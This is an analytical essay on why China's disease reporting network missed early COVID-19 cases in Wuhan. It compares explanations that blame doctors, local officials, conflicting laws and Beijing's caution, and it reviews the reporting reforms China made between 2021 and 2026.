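An intensive care doctor whom China Youth Daily calls Jing Kun decided to ignore them. After the meeting, his department opened more than ten isolation beds, which filled in less than three days. Most of the patients were unconscious and on ventilators, and their lungs looked white on scans. Jing reported all of them to the hospital's medical and infection control offices. None became an official case. Many had no link to the market, some had a temperature below 38 °C, and others had not had the required course of antibiotics. A hospital leader severely criticised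 Jing for reporting too many.

More than 60% of these patients tested positive when the hospital was later able to test them. The true share was probably higher, because the early tests missed many infections and some of the patients who tested negative had nearly recovered by then. During the 2013 bird flu outbreak, only about 8% of patients reported with pneumonia of unknown cause had H7N9. Jing's patients were much sicker than most, which partly explains the difference, but he still identified the new disease far better than the white criteria, which would have excluded all of his patients.

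Youfu Hospital followed the criteria. In early January, some of its staff and psychiatric inpatients developed fevers and dry coughs. The inpatients had not been to the market, and the doctors suspected that visiting relatives had brought in the virus. The hospital did not report the cases as pneumonia of unknown cause because most of the patients had no market history. When it told disease control officials about them around 10 January, the officials asked how people who had never been to the market could have the disease. On 7 February, disease control officials summoned Youfu's doctors and accused them of under-reporting. One doctor replied that the patients had not met the health commission's conditions.

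### No new cases

Wuhan's published total rose from 27 on 31 December to 44 on 3 January and 59 on 5 January. The National Health Commission was receiving these figures, since it gave the total of 44 to Hong Kong, whose Centre for Health Protection passed it on to schools the same day. The next notice, on 11 January, reduced the total to 41 and reported no new cases since 3 January.

The total fell to 41 because the city now counted only patients who had also tested positive for the virus, whereas earlier notices had included patients based on symptoms alone. Liu describes a meeting on 10 January at which Wuhan presented 41 confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected ones. The visiting national experts asked the city to announce both figures, but it announced only the 41. Liu's only source for this is a doctor who attended the meeting and is identified by a pseudonym. If the doctor is right,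 the national experts knew about the suspected cases, so Beijing knew more than the public did. However, members of the same expert team later complained that nobody had told them about infected medical staff or given them a formal report on the first cases.

From 11 to 15 January the city recorded no new cases at all. Hospital figures from the same weeks look very different:

| Date | Official figure | What hospitals saw |
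|---|---|---|
| 4–5 January | 59 cases | 102 fever patients in a day at one hospital, several times the usual number |
| 10 January | 41 confirmed cases | All 16 intensive care beds full at Zhongnan Hospital; 30 suspicious lung scans at Xinhua Hospital |
| 15 January | No new cases | 261 fever patients in a day in one emergency department |
| 16 January | 4 new cases, announced on 18 January | 48 suspected cases at Central Hospital |
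| 18 January | 136 new cases over two days, announced on 20 January | 86 suspicious lung scans at Xinhua Hospital |

The fever figures alone are weak evidence, because January is influenza season and most people with a fever would not have had COVID-19. The scan counts are stronger evidence. They come from U.S. Right to Know's *'The CT machines were crashing'*, which publishes a deleted Caixin interview with a Xinhua radiologist. The campaign group has not verified the radiologist's identity or every claim. But the radiologist's count of 137 suspicious scans on 22 January agrees with Caixin's *How Wuhan Lost Its Grip on Thousands of Suspected Coronavirus Cases* (2020), which reports that about half of 266 scans of fever patients at the hospital that day showed a similar infection.

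The number of suspicious scans rose fifteenfold between 5 and 10 January, then less than threefold in the next eight days. The early jump is too steep to reflect infections alone and probably includes patients who had heard rumours and moved from small clinics to a larger hospital, so the scans do not directly measure the epidemic's growth. But one hospital found 30 suspicious scans on the day the whole city had 41 official cases.

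On 12 January, doctors at Zhongnan Hospital told three visiting experts from the Wuhan health commission that hardly anyone could be confirmed under the existing standard. A patient then needed a market connection, a fever and a positive test. Peng Zhiyong, an intensive care doctor in Wuhan, told Caixin that his hospital had repeatedly given the authorities the same warning.

### Waiting for Beijing's laboratories

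Hospitals also could not easily get a positive test. On 3 January the National Health Commission ordered them to send samples only to designated laboratories, and told anyone else who held samples to destroy them or hand them over. This stopped hospitals from using commercial laboratories, which was how they had discovered the virus in December.

China CDC had sequenced the virus by 3 January and designed a test the next day. In 2013 it had sent its H7N9 test design to laboratories across the country within days. This time it gave the design to three little-known Shanghai companies, a choice Kang attributes to secrecy and personal ties. Provincial CDC staff had to send samples to Beijing for full genetic sequencing before the cases could enter the national count. A doctor at Union Hospital told Caixin that the process took three to five days.

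Some of the delay may have come from ordinary caution in confirming cases. The South China Morning Post's *China's post-Sars reporting system may explain long delays in announcing new cases* quotes a health official in Guangdong who described three steps: a positive local test, a second positive result from China CDC, and a decision by an expert panel. David Hui, an infectious disease specialist in Hong Kong, said the city also required positive results from two laboratories. Checking the first cases of a new disease twice is sensible, since a false result can cause panic or send investigators after the wrong virus, as Central Hospital's mistaken SARS result could have done.

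This explains why the number of confirmed cases rose slowly. But hospitals were supposed to enter suspected cases too, without waiting for laboratory results. Requiring a positive test defeated the purpose of the unknown-cause category.

Cases were also slow to reach the national count from Shenzhen, in Guangdong province, where neither the market rule nor Hubei's approvals applied. Wuhan's officials were therefore not the only obstacle. The microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung told Caixin that his team's own test had found the virus in six of seven members of a Shenzhen family by 12 January, and that he had informed CDCs at every level, including Beijing. According to Kang, China CDC's bulletins did not include these cases, and Shenzhen recorded its first confirmed case only on 19 January. Human Rights in China dates Yuen's report to the national commission to 17 January and gives a lower number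 of early positive tests. On either account, Shenzhen had evidence of infection before the national count showed any there.

### The count rises

After Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January, the National Health Commission issued the first national case definition on 15 January, and it replaced Wuhan's rules the next day. Patients now needed a history of travel to Wuhan or contact with any of its markets, rather than a link to the Huanan market. The definition set no minimum temperature, but it still required that antibiotics had failed, and confirmation still required sequencing.

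A second edition, which reached hospitals on 17 or 18 January, made larger changes. It covered people who lived in Wuhan, contacts of feverish patients from the city, and members of clusters. It also dropped the antibiotics condition and accepted an ordinary laboratory test as confirmation. All four invented patients would have counted as suspected cases under this edition, including the taxi driver on the day he arrived. When officials told Youfu Hospital on 17 January that a market connection was no longer necessary, it reported 30 fever patients at once.

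Wuhan announced four new cases on 18 January, 17 on 19 January and 136 on 20 January. The virus cannot have spread that fast in two days, so much of the increase was a backlog of earlier cases. The four patients announced on 18 January had fallen ill between 5 and 8 January and were ill throughout the days for which the city reported no new cases.

Testing capacity now limited how many cases the province could confirm. Hubei's CDC received its first test kits on 16 January and could process 200 to 300 samples a day, while more than 5,000 fever patients a day were seeking treatment in Wuhan. Samples still had to go from the district CDC to the city and then the province. The Xinhua radiologist claimed that each hospital had a quota of samples and that the provincial CDC expected few to be positive. Some rationing was unavoidable with so few tests, but the radiologist is the only source for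 the claim about expected results.

On 20 January the National Health Commission made the new disease notifiable, in class B but with the control measures for class A. The network gained a dedicated entry form for it on 24 January, the day after Wuhan closed its transport links. Wuhan's hospitals had filed no cards since 13 January, so the official total had climbed into the hundreds mostly through the health commissions and laboratories rather than the direct reporting network.

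Doctors could now enter the disease under its own name, but patients still needed a positive test to count as confirmed. Wuhan first disclosed how many suspected cases it had on 26 January, when the mayor said 2,209 were in hospital. On 12 February, Hubei began to include patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a positive test. It reported 14,840 new cases that day, 13,332 of them from the new category.

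## Why the network failed: four explanations compared

Liu points out that the Chinese government's history of the outbreak, the State Council Information Office's *Fighting Covid-19* (2020), does not mention the reporting system for pneumonia of unknown cause. Scholars and journalists have therefore had to work out why the direct reporting network failed. Some blame doctors who did not know how to report or saw no reason to. Others blame local officials who feared for their careers, a contradictory division of authority, or the caution of the leaders in Beijing. Most combine several explanations, but they disagree about which mattered most, and so about what China should change.

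### Doctors with no reason to report

Officials could block a report only after someone had thought to report a patient. Most of the doctors in the 2016 Anhui study had never heard of the system, and doctors in Wuhan were probably not much better informed.

Doctors also had little to gain from reporting. Li Jing, a hospital consultant, told the South China Morning Post that most Chinese hospitals have to cover their own costs and that they reward doctors for the income they bring in, not for the dangerous cases they report. A medium-sized hospital might give its fever clinic two million yuan a year, about half the budget of its oral medicine department. Chen Zhuo, a former economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the agency had set up a foundation to encourage doctors to report emerging diseases, and that Chinese doctors had no such incentive.

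This explains well why the network had no reports of the outbreak in mid-December, and it doesn't assume that anyone concealed anything. The network would probably have missed the first cases in almost any other Chinese city too.

Honest confusion explains the failure less well after 27 December. By 30 December hospitals had told the local CDCs about 25 patients, none of whom appeared in the network. Confusion might still account for this, since the rules on outbreaks allowed a hospital to telephone its local CDC. But Wuhan Central Hospital filed 14 cards between 8 and 10 January, and after 13 January no hospital in the city filed any for eleven days. Confusion about how to fill in a card doesn't explain why that hospital stopped, since its doctors had filed them only days earlier.

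### Officials who held reports back

Yang and Huang put more weight on politics. They argue that officials in Wuhan and Hubei knew by the end of December that the outbreak was serious, and tried to manage it within the province because bad news would have hurt them. Huang accepts that the public health system had loopholes but considers the root cause political.

The timing of local political meetings supports them. Every January, Chinese cities and provinces hold the "two sessions", meetings of the local legislature and an advisory body. Wuhan's ran from 6 to 10 January 2020, and the city's health commission published no updates during them. Hubei's ran from 11 to 17 January, and the commission reported no new cases until they were over. Officials tightened the approval rules in the same two weeks. According to a Caixin report that Huang cites, provincial health officials intervened on 9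 January to delete two cases that Zhongnan Hospital had submitted.

Local officials also misled visiting experts. Shen Kui writes in The Regulatory Review that the second national expert team toured six hospitals with the city health commission. The experts repeatedly asked whether any doctors or nurses had fallen ill, and were told each time that none had. Liu recounts that when national experts asked local officials at a meeting to report truthfully, the officials asked whether the experts suspected them of concealment. Huang writes that even on 19 January, doctors at the hospitals a third team visited answered its questions from a script.

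Some of what officials did looks more like self-deception than concealment. On 18 January, 40,000 households in Baibuting, a residential district of Wuhan, held their annual New Year banquet. The mayor later said the city had allowed it because officials believed the disease spread between people only to a limited extent. The economist Xu Chenggang (2020) writes in *武漢疫情揭示的制度問題* that Hubei's top leaders attended a New Year gala in Wuhan on 21 January, the day after experts had confirmed on national television that the disease did spread between people. Leaders who thought they were hiding another SARS would probably not have gone. Yang also counts errors of judgment among the causes, writing that officials and experts focused too much on the market and too little on spread between people.

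Local concealment cannot account for all the missing cases. The infections that Yuen Kwok-yung found in Shenzhen did not appear in China CDC's bulletins, although Hubei's officials had no say over whether those infections were reported. China CDC officials whom Huang cites also say that Wuhan entered some cases of pneumonia of unknown cause in the network between 3 and 10 January. If so, at least some of the cards from Wuhan's hospitals reached Beijing while China CDC's bulletins were recording no new cases, and someone there either did not count them or did not act on them.

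Huang also cites the dismissals that followed. In February the Party removed the party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan and the two top officials of the provincial health commission. No national health official lost a post, whereas the health minister lost his in 2003. The dismissals are weak evidence of who was responsible, because the leaders who chose whom to dismiss had an interest in who was blamed.

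### Central reporting, local command

Wuhan should not have been able to override a national reporting system. Lv and colleagues trace its ability to do so to two conflicting reforms after SARS. The direct reporting network centralised information, but the Emergency Response Law of 2007 gave command to local governments because SARS had shown that health authorities could not run an emergency involving many other departments.

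That law has four levels of emergency, and the State Council takes charge only at Level I, the most serious. At the other three, the local government directs disease surveillance and decides both how serious the emergency is and when to warn the public. The local health commission and local CDC must obey it, while the National Health Commission can only advise.

Wuhan officials could therefore lawfully collect reports outside the network. At 3:10 p.m. on 30 December, the city's health commission told hospitals to email it their cases by 4 p.m. Hospitals that complied were following a binding order. Lv and colleagues point out that the law penalised concealing or delaying a report, but not sending it outside the network.

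The laws also conflicted over who should warn the public. Shen notes that the emergency law requires every local government from county level upwards to issue warnings, while the infectious disease law allows only the national and provincial health authorities to do so. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, relied on the infectious disease law when he defended himself on television, saying he could release information only with authorisation.

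China CDC could see what the network reported but had almost no power to act on it. Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist who became famous during SARS, complained in February 2020 that it was only a "technical department". He said it could neither report directly to the central government nor warn the public, and that new epidemics would follow unless this changed. The expert teams had little more power. Local officials told the second team when it arrived that the outbreak was a local matter and that the experts were there to help. On 13 January the National Health Commission advised Wuhan to reduce crowded gatherings, but the Baibuting banquet took place five days later. Ciqi Mei, whose work Yang summarises, argues that the commission and the local authorities followed different logics within a system that was both centralised and decentralised.

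This explains how local officials could keep cases out of the network, but not why they chose to. The same laws were in force in 2013, when hospitals in Shanghai took only six days to report the city's first H7N9 patient. Lv and colleagues explain the officials' choice by career incentives, so their account includes much of Yang's and Huang's.

They may also underrate the National Health Commission's power over local bodies. On 3 January it issued an order on samples and publication that threatened offenders nationwide with severe treatment. In mid-January its case definition replaced Wuhan's. The Commission could evidently make local bodies obey, but there is no record of a comparable order telling Wuhan's hospitals to enter every suspected patient in the network.

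### What Beijing did once it knew

The order of 3 January is one of the main reasons why some observers blame the central government itself. Between 31 December and 20 January, central bodies did a good deal in private and allowed the public to hear much less:

| Date | What central bodies did | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Sent officials and a first expert team to Wuhan | 27 cases, with no clear sign of spread between people |
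| 3 January | Banned unauthorised publication and restricted testing | 44 cases |
| 7 January | Discussed the outbreak in the Politburo Standing Committee | State media reported the meeting but not the outbreak |
| 8 January | Sent a second expert team | On 9 January, that a new coronavirus was the probable cause |
| 14 January | Told provincial health officials to prepare for a pandemic | No clear evidence of spread between people |
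| 15 January | Raised China CDC's internal response to the highest level | A low risk of sustained spread between people |
| 20 January | Heard the findings of a third expert team | The virus spreads between people, and medical staff have caught it |

U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* gives a Google Translate version of the 3 January order, which the campaign group obtained by suing the US State Department. Besides setting rules on samples, the order forbade anyone to release information about the disease without permission. Its stated purpose was biosafety, which is a reasonable ground for keeping an unidentified virus out of ordinary laboratories, where it could infect the staff, but a poor one for stopping scientists from publishing results. Caixin reports that two days before the order, Hubei's provincial health commission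 telephoned a genomics company and told it to stop testing and destroy its samples.

Such restrictions probably delayed the release of the virus's genome. China CDC had sequenced it by 3 January, according to a paper by its staff that the Congressional Research Service cites, although the official timeline gives 7 January. Zhang Yongzhen's team at Fudan University in Shanghai sequenced it independently on 5 January and warned the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and spread through the respiratory tract. The team published the first sequence on 11 January, and China CDC and other institutions then released theirs. On 12 January, Shanghai's health commission closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification", without giving a reason.

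The evidence for the 7 January discussion comes from Xi Jinping, the Party's leader. In a speech on 3 February, he said of the meeting, "I set requirements for disease prevention and control". The Party journal Qiushi published the speech later that month, and in English as *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (2020). Xi's requirements remain secret, but Huang infers from leaked information and the government's later conduct that Xi wanted officials to contain the outbreak without spoiling the New Year holiday, a policy known in Chinese as "tense inside, relaxed outside". The speech shows that the leadership knew of the outbreak two weeks before it warned the public, but not that it knew how bad the outbreak was, and Huang thinks it did not.

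The expert missions gave the leaders little reason for alarm. On 6 January Xu Jianguo, who headed the first team, told a Hong Kong newspaper that there was "absolutely no chance" of the disease spreading widely through holiday travel. The Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020) reports that the teams looked for severe pneumonia in people who had been to the market, and so missed milder cases and those with no link to it. Wang Guangfa, who led the second team and caught the virus himself, wrote in March that he had always suspected it was spreading between people.

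The experts' conclusions spread beyond Wuhan. WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), a statement of 12 January that drew on information from the National Health Commission, reported no infections among health workers, although at least seven had fallen ill by then.

Officials in Beijing became more concerned after a case in Thailand on 13 January. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo that the Associated Press obtained from an anonymous source and checked with two other people, he called the outbreak "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003". Clusters of cases suggested possible spread between people, according to the memo, and every area must prepare for a pandemic. The commission then sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions on finding patients, opening fever clinics and protecting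 staff, and told them not to post these online. China CDC set up 14 working groups for its own response. It appointed Li Qun to lead one of them, and the same day Li told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low.

On 14 January a government commission began a national hygiene drive to clean up markets and encourage habits that prevent infection. The University of Glasgow's *China's Mid-January 2020 'Patriotic Health Campaign'* notes that the campaign never mentioned the coronavirus. The People's Daily, which officials read closely for signs of the leadership's priorities, carried nothing on the epidemic until 21 January.

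No document explains why the leaders waited six days. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, guessed that they wanted to avoid trouble before the national political meetings in March and to see how the outbreak developed. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, was more forgiving, noting that health officials who raise a false alarm lose credibility. Ray Yip, a former head of the US disease control agency's office in China, considered the delay reasonable because the government was already taking the right steps in private.

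Xu Chenggang argues that excessive centralisation caused both the hesitation in Beijing and the concealment in Wuhan. Superiors reward officials for measurable results, such as growth, railways and airports, but they cannot set targets in advance for an emergency whose details are unknown. An official who acts alone therefore risks punishment and gains nothing, so the safest course is to suppress rumours, guess what superiors want and wait for orders. Once an order comes, stopping the epidemic becomes the target, and officials pursue it regardless of the consequences. In Xu's view, this explains why Hubei went from denial to closing a city of 11 million people within days.

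This fits quite well with the account of Lv and colleagues, who think local governments had too much authority, though the two seem to conflict. Wuhan's leaders had the legal power to act but good reason to wait until Beijing wanted them to. The disagreement is about the remedy. Lv and colleagues suggest giving the higher health authorities binding power over reporting and emergency levels, while Xu would expect that to give local officials one more superior to wait for. Beijing's silence after 14 January supports Xu. Lv and colleagues concede that their proposal assumes China CDC would act in the national interest, unaffected by the Party's concerns.

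Caution among central officials cannot explain why the network had no reports of the outbreak in December, before Beijing knew of it. Central officials controlled what the public learned, but there is no evidence that national leaders wanted hospitals to leave cases out of the network. The commission sent its first team within hours of learning of the outbreak, and its handbook told hospitals to report cases.

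### The official account and its merits

The Chinese government denies that there was a failure. The State Council Information Office's *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025) maintains that China released information promptly, openly and transparently, kept WHO regularly informed from 3 January 2020 and had rules against withholding or delaying reports of infection.

Some of this is fair. Wuhan announced its first 27 cases the day after the head of China CDC heard of them. Scientists took more than four months to identify the SARS virus after the first patient fell ill, but this time they identified a new coronavirus within about two weeks of the first doctor's report. Laboratories abroad could then design their own tests from the published genome.

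The scientific uncertainty was also real. Many of the patients known in early January had been to one market, and they could have caught an animal virus there without any spread between people. H7N9 had infected many people in 2013 without spreading easily between them. According to the 2020 white paper, the National Health Commission said at the 14 January teleconference that there was great uncertainty about how the disease spread and that more research was needed.

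But officials had created part of that uncertainty. Wuhan's case definition excluded most patients who could have shown that the virus spread between people, and hospitals hid the infections among their staff. Beijing also told provincial health officials that the virus might be spreading between people and that they should prepare for the worst, while it told television viewers that the risk was low. If officials were unsure, they had reason to tell the public that the risk was not yet known.

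Some of the government's specific claims do not fit the record. The 2025 white paper describes Wuhan as releasing information more and more often after 31 December, although the city published nothing from 6 to 10 January. According to the 2020 version, Wuhan tested "all relevant cases" from 10 January, six days before Hubei's CDC received its first test kits. This could be true only if "relevant" meant the few patients who met the city's narrow criteria.

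### How the delay divides

About four weeks passed between Zhang Jixian's report to the Jianghan district CDC on 27 December and the closure of Wuhan on 23 January. Better reporting could have shortened the part of that period before 31 December. After that, the central government knew of the outbreak, and progress depended on its leaders' decisions.

| Period | Length | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
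| 27–30 December | 3 days | Hospitals and local CDCs knew of patients whom Beijing had not heard about |
| 31 December–13 January | 2 weeks | Beijing knew of the outbreak but not its size, and did not warn the public |
| 14–20 January | 6 days | Beijing was preparing for a pandemic but had not told the public |
| 20–23 January | 3 days | The government had warned the public but not yet closed the city |

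The first delay is eight days if counted from the Central Hospital patient of 22 December. Most of the delay before 27 December probably happened because doctors were unfamiliar with the reporting category. The best explanation for the next three days is that hospitals and local CDCs handled the outbreak locally, which both the emergency law and career incentives encouraged.

The failure in the two weeks after 31 December is harder to attribute to a single cause, because missing reports and slow decisions made each other worse. Huang cites an Imperial College London estimate that about 1,723 people in Wuhan had developed symptoms by 12 January, when the official total was 41. Leaders who saw only the official total had less reason to act. But if Liu's account of the 10 January meeting is right, the national experts, at least, knew that this total was incomplete.

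After 14 January, poor reporting is no longer a good excuse for the central government's delay in warning the public. The government did not know how many people were infected, but it was worried enough to order preparations for a pandemic. The Associated Press estimates that more than 3,000 people caught the virus during the six days before the warning.

### What earlier action would have saved

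The most widely cited estimates of the effect of the delay come from a model by Shengjie Lai and colleagues at the University of Southampton. They calculated that China would have had about two-thirds fewer cases if it had begun its control measures one week earlier, 86% fewer if it had begun two weeks earlier, and 95% fewer if it had begun three weeks earlier. Zhong Nanshan's team used a separate model and estimated that locking down Wuhan and issuing a warning five days earlier would have halved the number of infections.

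These results follow mainly from the speed at which cases multiply. If starting a week earlier leaves one-third of the cases, starting two weeks earlier leaves about a third of that third. For a start *d* days earlier, the share of cases remaining is roughly (1/3)^(*d*/7), which corresponds to an epidemic that doubles every 4.4 days. This simple formula comes close to all four published figures, and it gives a rough idea of what each delay was worth:

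| Start earlier by | Corresponding delay | Cases avoided, by the formula | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Zhang's report to the call from China CDC's head | 38% | |
| 5 days | | 54% | About 50% |
| 6 days | Teleconference to public warning | 61% | |
| 7 days | | 67% | About 66% |
| 8 days | Central Hospital patient's transfer to the call | 72% | |
| 14 days | | 89% | 86% |
| 21 days | | 96% | 95% |

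The percentages apply only to cases in China. A smaller Chinese epidemic would not have reduced the pandemic by the same proportion, because many other governments did little in the nearly two months between the warning of 20 January and the worst of their own outbreaks. It might still have delayed the spread abroad, because some of the about five million people who left Wuhan before the city closed carried the virus.

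More importantly, the Southampton figures assume that the measures would have started earlier at full strength. Those measures were restricting travel, keeping people apart, and finding and isolating patients. A public warning alone would have achieved less, although the Associated Press presents the one-week figure as the effect of an earlier warning. The 95% figure assumes that the measures began three weeks before 23 January, on 2 January, when Wuhan had announced 27 cases and no deaths. It is hard to imagine any government closing a city of 11 million people on that evidence, so the figure is best read as an upper limit.

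Earlier reporting might not have led to earlier measures either. If Central Hospital had entered its patient in the network on 22 December, national experts had reached Wuhan the next day, and everything else had happened at the same pace, the city would have closed on 15 January and China would have avoided about 70% of its cases. But the later steps depended on events other than the first report. The case in Thailand prompted the teleconference, and the third expert team became certain about spread between people when it learned that one patient at Union Hospital had infected 14 members of staff. An earlier report from a hospital would not have brought either event forward by eight days. Experts arriving on 23 December would also have found far fewer patients and might have gone home reassured, as the first two teams more or less did.

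A working network might have helped more in January than in December. If hospitals had entered every suspected case from 3 January, China CDC would have seen cases rise day by day, including among people who had never been to the market and doctors infected at work. The leaders could still have kept quiet, but they would have found it much harder to believe that the outbreak was under control.

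## How China rebuilt disease reporting after Wuhan

China kept the direct reporting network after the pandemic and, between 2021 and 2026, added a national agency, new sources of data, two laws and cash rewards for doctors. In October 2023 Wang Hesheng, the head of the new agency, told legislators that COVID-19 had exposed shortcomings in the legal system for monitoring outbreaks and giving early warning. He was franker than the government has been in its white papers, where it admits no failure.

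Most of the reforms came late. The National Health Commission published a draft revision of the infectious disease law in October 2020, but the legislature did not pass a revision until 30 April 2025. Yang thinks the draft stalled because the government's COVID-19 policy was still changing. Until December 2022 that policy was "zero-COVID", the attempt to stamp out every outbreak, and the policy's legitimacy depended on presenting the response as a success. Early funding went mainly to laboratories, equipment and treatment facilities.

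| Date | Reform | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | National disease control agency | China CDC could not give orders to local CDCs |
| August 2024 | "Multi-trigger" surveillance guidance | The network depended on doctors' diagnoses |
| September 2025 | Revised Infectious Diseases Law takes effect | The old law had no article on direct reporting |
| November 2025 | Public Health Emergency Response Law takes effect | Reports of outbreaks passed through local review |
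| November 2025 | Notice on tips from the public | Beijing had to rely on leaks and chat groups |
| December 2025 | Surveillance measures | Hospitals had no general duty to report unusual signals |
| February 2026 | Rewards for first reporters | Doctors gained nothing by reporting |

### The new agency

The National Disease Control and Prevention Administration opened in May 2021, and the government settled the agency's powers and staff early in 2022. It belongs to the National Health Commission and ranks just below a ministry. The commission transferred its departments for disease control and public health inspection to the new agency. According to Yang, the agency has 170 posts, compared with 464 at the commission.

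China CDC could only advise the centers below it. But the administration "leads" the professional work of CDCs at every level under the Infectious Diseases Law, and it can also carry out inspections. If a city CDC kept its cases out of the network again, this government department in Beijing would now have clear authority to object.

But each province, city and county also has its own disease control bureau, which belongs to the local government. Although the head of a city CDC has a stronger professional superior than in 2019, local governments still pay for disease control in their areas.

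The local bureaus were also slow to open. While zero-COVID lasted, the vice-premier in charge told officials to keep working under the old arrangements during the transition. Hubei opened its provincial bureau only in May 2023, and national officials did not declare the reorganisation complete at all levels until September 2024.

### Signals that need no diagnosis

In December 2023 the State Council's General Office set 2030 as the target for a rebuilt disease control system with unified monitoring and command. The administration's August 2024 guidance describes a "multi-trigger" monitoring system, in which several kinds of data can set off an alarm. An outbreak may therefore be detected even if no doctor has reported a case.

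The surveillance measures of 28 December 2025 require hospitals to track diseases of unknown cause, groups of symptoms and the number of patients arriving with fever. Disease control bureaus must arrange monitoring of animals, insects and the environment, and follow online discussion and internet drug sales. Blood banks and testing laboratories must report too. Software in hospitals is supposed to collect much of the data automatically.

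Some of the technical groundwork dates only from 1 June 2026, when eight new standards took effect (杨 and 史, 2026, *今年6月起实施 国家疾控局发布8项疾控领域新标准*). The standards include a format for extracting symptoms from electronic medical records, an interface for laboratory results and a method for finding the COVID-19 virus in sewage.

Counts of fever patients would have helped more in January 2020 than in December 2019. In December, a few dozen patients in a city of 11 million would have gone unnoticed among the influenza cases. But by mid-January, hospitals were seeing far more fever patients than usual while the city reported no new cases, and a national system that counted visits could have shown the contradiction.

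Laboratory reports are more promising for December 2019, because commercial laboratories had identified a new coronavirus before anyone knew how many people were ill. The Public Health Emergency Response Law requires a laboratory to report a possible emergency to its local CDC within two hours. Vision Medicals, which found the virus on 27 December, is in Guangzhou. On a plain reading, the law would have required it to tell disease control officials there, who had much less reason than Wuhan's to keep the news quiet.

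Automatic collection could also take the decision to send data away from hospitals, but it would still depend on what doctors wrote. Software reading the scan report of the infected nurse at Wuhan Central Hospital would have found "scattered infection", the wording that replaced "viral pneumonia".

The new channels are in one respect less direct than the old one, in which a case card appears in the national database as soon as a hospital enters it. Under the surveillance measures, a hospital that notices an abnormal signal analyses it and reports it to the local CDC, and the software is to work with platforms that the provinces run. The measures don't require Beijing to see the raw signals at the same time. More signals will also mean more false alarms, and local staff already had to dismiss hundreds of those for every real outbreak.

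### Who must report, and to whom

The Infectious Diseases Law now covers "sudden infectious diseases of unknown cause" alongside the three classes of named diseases. Hospitals and their staff must report such a disease, or a newly emerging one, through the network within two hours of discovering it. Order 37 had set a similar deadline for outbreaks, but that was a ministry rule, and the duty is now national law.

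The Public Health Emergency Response Law applies the same deadline to outbreaks reported as events, including ones that a doctor only thinks possible. Together the laws create this route:

| Who has the news | Whom they must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or doctor | Direct reporting network | 2 hours |
| Testing laboratory | CDC where it is located | 2 hours, for a possible emergency |
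| Member of the public | Nearby hospital, CDC or disease control bureau | Promptly |
| Local CDC | Health commission and bureau in its area, and the CDC above | 2 hours, including checking |
| Local health commission or bureau | Its own government, the level above and the national authorities | Immediately |
| County government | Government one level up, or higher if necessary | Immediately |

The local health commission and bureau must inform Beijing, their own government and the next level up at the same time. If everyone had followed these rules after Zhang Jixian's hospital recognised its cluster on 27 December 2019, national officials would have heard of it in little more than four hours instead of three days.

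Two hours is very little time to check a report of an unknown illness. The 2007 rules allowed a day for field investigation. But the short deadline may be useful because it gives local officials less room to delay a report until they are certain. Neither law specifies whether Beijing can see an event report before the local CDC has checked it. Under the emergency law, the National Health Commission is to write the detailed reporting rules with the administration.

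The two-hour reporting period also starts only when someone "discovers" a disease of unknown cause. Under the 2007 procedure, discovery required three to five days of antibiotics and a meeting of the hospital's experts. The new laws do not mention the expert committees, so they do not abolish them.

China CDC's reporting rules of April 2026, which explain how to diagnose and report each disease, give doctors little help with pneumonia of unknown cause. Their contents list has 67 entries, from plague to Nipah virus, but none for this category. The older criteria may still apply, or the general reporting norms may cover it. GMT8 Press' *The National Health Commission issued new regulations to strengthen requirements for reporting* (2026) describes the latest norms as stricter on new diseases and outbreaks of unknown cause.

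The April rules also narrow the SARS category. Hospitals now report only confirmed cases, normally after a positive test for the virus, so a doctor whose patient has all the signs of SARS but no test result cannot use it. China CDC says it revised the 2008 standard in line with the one for COVID-19. The change will prevent false alarms about SARS, but it removes one of the few ways a doctor could have reported a similar new disease before a test existed.

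The law treats influenza differently, because its list of notifiable diseases includes human infection with "new subtypes" of the virus. A new subtype, as H7N9 once was, would therefore be notifiable from the first patient, even before it had a name. The list has no such entry for new coronaviruses, so hospitals would at first have to report one as a newly emerging disease or a disease of unknown cause.

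The law also lets governments act before they know the cause of an outbreak. Any local government at county level or above may apply the measures for class A diseases, such as isolating patients and observing their contacts, if it judges them necessary. It must inform the government above it, which can cancel the measures. Applying them as national policy still requires the State Council's approval. Yang considers this power to act under uncertainty perhaps the most direct legal correction of the hesitation in Wuhan.

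### Interference, penalties and immunity

Both laws forbid what Wuhan's officials did in January 2020. Under the Infectious Diseases Law, "No unit or individual may interfere with infectious disease reporting." An instruction to wait for notice from superiors, like the one Central Hospital received on 3 January, would plainly break this rule. An order to email cases to the health commission might be allowed if the hospital could also enter them in the network.

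Hospitals and their staff face the heaviest penalties. A hospital that conceals or delays a report risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan and the loss of its licence. The staff responsible can be suspended for six months to a year or barred from practice, much as under Order 37. Under the Infectious Diseases Law, local governments that interfere face official criticism and an order to correct their conduct, and individuals face disciplinary action in serious cases. The emergency law also penalises officials who fail to issue a warning and so allow the harm to spread, which gives them at least some reason to issue one.

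The hierarchy that caused the failure in Wuhan still does most of the enforcement. The government one level up disciplines local governments, and disease control bureaus at county level and above punish hospitals. A hospital in the same position as those in Wuhan would have to choose between breaking the law and defying the local officials who enforce it.

Order 37 had directed complaints about violations to the local health commission. Now anyone may report a violation to a government or disease control department at county level or above, which in principle includes the national one. The authorities must keep the person's identity confidential, and higher departments can take over a matter that a lower one has neglected.

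People who report a suspected outbreak "bear no legal liability" if an investigation finds that there wasn't one. Many Chinese commentators call this immunity whistleblower protection. It does not expressly require good faith, but a separate article punishes anyone who deliberately invents or spreads false information about an outbreak. Individuals face a fine of up to 1,000 yuan, and more serious cases can lead to police or criminal penalties.

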